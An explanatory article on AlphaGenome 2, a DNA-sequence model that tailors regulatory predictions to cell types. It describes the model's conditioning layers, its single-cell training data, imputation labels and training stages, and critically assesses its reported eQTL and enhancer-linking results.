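The model represents the condition as an embedding, a list of 256 numbers. For tissues and cells in the training data, it looks the list up in a table that it learned during training. It then adds numbers that represent the species and uses the result to adjust its internal description of the DNA. If x is one of the numbers in that description, the adjusted value is

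x′ = tanh(a) × x + b,

where the network calculates a and b from the condition. Each type of number in the description has its own a and b, and they apply at every position in the DNA.

As a simplified example, suppose x measures how closely a piece of DNA matches the GATA1 motif, and x is 2 at some enhancer. For developing red blood cells, the network might calculate a = 1.5 and b = 0, which gives x′ = 1.81. For neurons, it might calculate a = 0.1, which gives x′ = 0.20. The motif would then have a large effect on the later layers for blood and almost none for neurons. In the real network, a single number rarely corresponds this closely to one motif.

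AlphaGenome 2 makes this adjustment in every convolutional block of the encoder and decoder and in every transformer block. The transformer blocks combine information from distant parts of the sequence, so adjusting them for cell type lets the network combine different enhancers in blood and in neurons. If the cell type were added only at the end, the representation of a promoter would already contain the same mixture of distant enhancers for every cell type, and the output head would have to separate them.

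An ablation by the developers, Gayoso and colleagues, supports this explanation. Adding the condition only in the decoder or the output layers made the model hardly better than one without a condition. Most of the improvement came from adding it in the encoder and the transformers.

The disadvantage is that a researcher who doesn't know which cell type matters has to run AlphaGenome 2 again for each candidate.

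### New training data from single cells

Gayoso and colleagues also changed the training data. In single-cell RNA-seq, experimenters tag each cell's RNA with its own barcode before sequencing, so they can trace each fragment to its cell. Single-cell ATAC-seq does the same for accessible DNA. One cell yields too little material for a reliable track, so researchers add up the data from all cells of the same type. The resulting pseudobulk track resembles a bulk track of a pure cell type.

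Gayoso and colleagues added 3,977 such tracks from 36 human and mouse studies, as well as DNA methylation in 185 human tissues and cell types. In methylation, cells attach a small chemical group to the letter C, mostly where a G follows it. The predicted value is the fraction of DNA copies that carry this group. Google DeepMind's documentation gives the number of distinct human samples for each output of the two models.

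| Output | Samples, original model | Samples, AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk RNA-seq | 285 | 306 |
| Single-cell RNA-seq | 0 | 1,943 |
| DNase-seq | 305 | 330 |
| Bulk ATAC-seq | 167 | 178 |
| Single-cell ATAC-seq | 0 | 704 |
| Histone marks | 219 | 221 |
| Transcription factor binding | 163 | 181 |
| Splice site usage and junctions | 282 | 227 |
| DNA contacts | 12 | 73 |
| DNA methylation | 0 | 185 |

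Most of the growth is in gene expression and accessibility. The number of samples with histone marks rose by only two, so AlphaGenome 2 has far more data on which genes rare cell types use than on their histone marks. The number of splicing samples fell. Many single-cell methods read only one end of each RNA molecule, which reveals little about how the cell joined the exons. Google DeepMind advises users to score splicing variants only in conditions with measured splicing or full-length RNA-seq data.

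The pseudobulk tracks also depend on the cell labels in the original studies. If one study separates two kinds of T cell and another labels them all as T cells, the model trains on a separate track for each kind from the first study and a mixed track from the second.

### Predicting assays that nobody has run

AlphaGenome 2 uses one set of output weights for each type of experiment, shared across all conditions, instead of the earlier separate weights for each track. The condition now acts inside the network, so the model can combine any output with any condition, even H3K27ac with a cell type that has no H3K27ac track. For example, the model might learn how H3K27ac relates to DNA and cell type from liver and neurons, and learn which DNA is open in a rare immune cell from ATAC-seq. It could then predict H3K27ac in that immune cell. Filling in a missing measurement this way is called imputation.

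Human ChIP-seq data for transcription factors include 772 factors and 181 kinds of sample, but the 1,709 measured tracks cover little more than 1% of the roughly 140,000 possible pairs. Imputing missing measurements is therefore a clear benefit of predicting the readouts together, since a model that predicted only H3K27ac would have no training data for a cell type with only ATAC-seq data.

Google DeepMind labels every prediction according to the evidence behind it:

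- **Observed** means that the training data include this measurement for this condition.
- **Imputed, supported** means that the measurement is missing, but the model can infer it from another readout measured in the same condition.
- **Imputed, exploratory** means that the company hasn't benchmarked this kind of prediction, and users should treat it as a hypothesis.

The labels matter when comparing readouts to find a variant's mechanism, because in a complete set of predictions for one cell type, only the expression values may be based on measurements. For the *TAL1* mutation, Avsec and colleagues had to average contact maps over unrelated tissues. AlphaGenome 2 can predict a map for the blood-forming cells, but if that map is exploratory, it may be no more reliable than the average.

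### Training in four stages

Gayoso and colleagues trained the model in four stages:

1. **Pretraining.** They trained eight models from different random starts to predict the measured tracks in all the reference conditions, the tissues and cells for which they had data.
2. **Condition refinement.** They froze most of each model and continued to train only the condition embeddings and the layers that apply them. The models could then improve the differences between cell types without changing what they had learned about DNA in general.
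3. **Distillation.** They trained one student to reproduce the average prediction of the eight models on randomly mutated sequences. The original AlphaGenome had 64 teachers.
4. **Post-training.** They froze the student and connected it to a separate network that reads the RNA profiles of single cells, so that the model could accept conditions from outside its table.

All the DNA still came from the human and mouse reference genomes, so the extra cell types alone give little reason to expect AlphaGenome 2 to accurately predict expression differences between people.

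### Conditions from a researcher's own cells

The fourth stage extends AlphaGenome 2 to cells that were not in its training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Gayoso and colleagues trained one on more than 100 million human single-cell RNA profiles. The autoencoder has to reconstruct each profile of thousands of genes from 256 numbers, so it must capture the main differences between cells. A small additional network then converts the 256 numbers into the embeddings that AlphaGenome 2 already uses.

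A researcher who has sequenced RNA from inflamed gut tissue, for example, can select up to 256 cells of one type and submit their profiles with a DNA sequence. The model then predicts how the sequence would be regulated in those cells, without further training. This works only for human cells, and Google DeepMind warns that it may fail if the cells differ substantially from those in training. The company recommends starting with a condition from the table, which covers most uses.

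Measured RNA in the input makes some predictions easier because it already shows which genes a cell uses. A good prediction of the cell's gene expression therefore reflects that measurement as well as the DNA. Variant scores avoid this problem because the condition is the same for the REF and ALT sequences, so any difference between the two predictions must come from the DNA change.

But a fixed condition leaves out some real effects. If a variant lowers the expression of a transcription factor, the cell will contain less of that factor, and the expression of hundreds of genes elsewhere in the genome may change in response. AlphaGenome 2 can predict the drop in the factor's expression but not the changes that follow, because the condition still describes a cell with the normal amount of the factor.

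### Finding causal variants in immune cells

The main published test of variant effects uses TenK10K, a study with enough donors to map eQTLs separately in different types of immune cell. The test covers 28 cell types, according to the Chinese news report *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026). The model has to distinguish variants that probably change expression from others that don't.

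The developers set the score threshold so that 90% of the selected variants were causal, then measured what share of all causal variants the model found. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 found 30%, compared with 16% for the original model after fine-tuning on single-cell data. Their abstract rounds this 1.9-fold increase to a doubling.

If a set of variants included 1,000 causal ones, AlphaGenome 2 would select about 333 variants, 300 of them causal. The fine-tuned original would select about 178, 160 of them causal. This is a large improvement, but AlphaGenome 2 would still miss 700 causal variants.

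The original AlphaGenome was also trained on single-cell data, so access to such data can't by itself explain AlphaGenome 2's gain over it. But the two models differ in several other ways, including the amount and variety of their training data, so this test alone doesn't show how much of the gain is due to conditioning. AlphaGenome 2 also did better than specialized models trained on the target datasets.

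The 90% precision applies only to the mix of variants in the test. If the test had equal numbers of causal and non-causal variants, a threshold that 30% of the causal variants pass would let through about 3.3% of the others. In a real search with 20 non-causal variants for every causal one, the same threshold would give a precision of 31%.

文婷 also reports that a score for predicting whether variants raise or lower expression rose from 23% to 43%. These figures are probably the share of eQTLs for which the model can predict the direction at some required accuracy, like the 41% that the original model reached on GTEx eQTLs. They can't be the share of directions predicted correctly, since guessing would get 50% right.

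High recall in 28 cell types also doesn't prove that the model can tell those cell types apart. If a variant lowers a gene's expression in every type of immune cell, a model that ignored cell type could still detect the effect in all 28. A stricter test would use variants that affect expression in one cell type but not another, or in opposite directions in the two, and check whether the model predicts the right effect in each. This test would also need enough cells of both types, because a study with too few cells of a rare type can miss an eQTL that is there.

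Blood is also one of the easiest tissues to collect from many people, so there is good evidence to check the model against in immune cells. There is much less for cells such as developing neurons.

### Linking enhancers to genes

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 also outperforms the fine-tuned original and specialized single-cell models at linking distant enhancers to the genes they control. It makes sense that conditioning would help here, because the same enhancer may act on a gene in one cell type and be closed in another. CRISPRi experiments that silence enhancers at their natural locations provide the most direct check, but the researchers note that experiments on chromosomal DNA are practical only at a limited number of sites and in cell types that are easy to work with.

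They have nevertheless used the model to predict enhancer–gene links in hundreds of human cell types and to score nearly 7 million common or trait-associated variants. For each trait, a researcher can look up the variant most likely to be responsible, the gene it affects, the direction of the effect and the cell type. These predictions are most useful where no experiment exists, but their accuracy is also least certain there. A link predicted in a common blood cell deserves more confidence than one in a cell type for which the model was trained only on RNA data.

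### Evidence from outside Google DeepMind

All the performance figures for AlphaGenome 2 come from its developers, and the outside evidence so far is mainly comments from scientists. 文婷 reports that Sarah Teichmann, a Cambridge professor who co-founded the Human Cell Atlas, which aims to catalogue the body's cells, is most excited that the model adapts to new single-cell data without retraining, even when there are only a few cells.

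James Lee's team spent a year and a half on experiments to find a clue to the cause of inflammatory bowel disease. Lee told *Nature* that AlphaGenome 2 produced the answer in 30 minutes. This is encouraging because the disease involves particular immune cells, and a bulk tissue track could easily have hidden the effect. But the team already knew the answer, so it was clear which result would count as a success. In a new case, the model's prediction would be a hypothesis that the team would still have to confirm with experiments.

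Outside researchers can use the API to test the model's predictions on new variants and cells, but they can't change its design without the code and weights. Google DeepMind plans to release these after a journal publishes the full paper. Until then, the finding that early conditioning produces most of the gain depends on the developers' own ablation.
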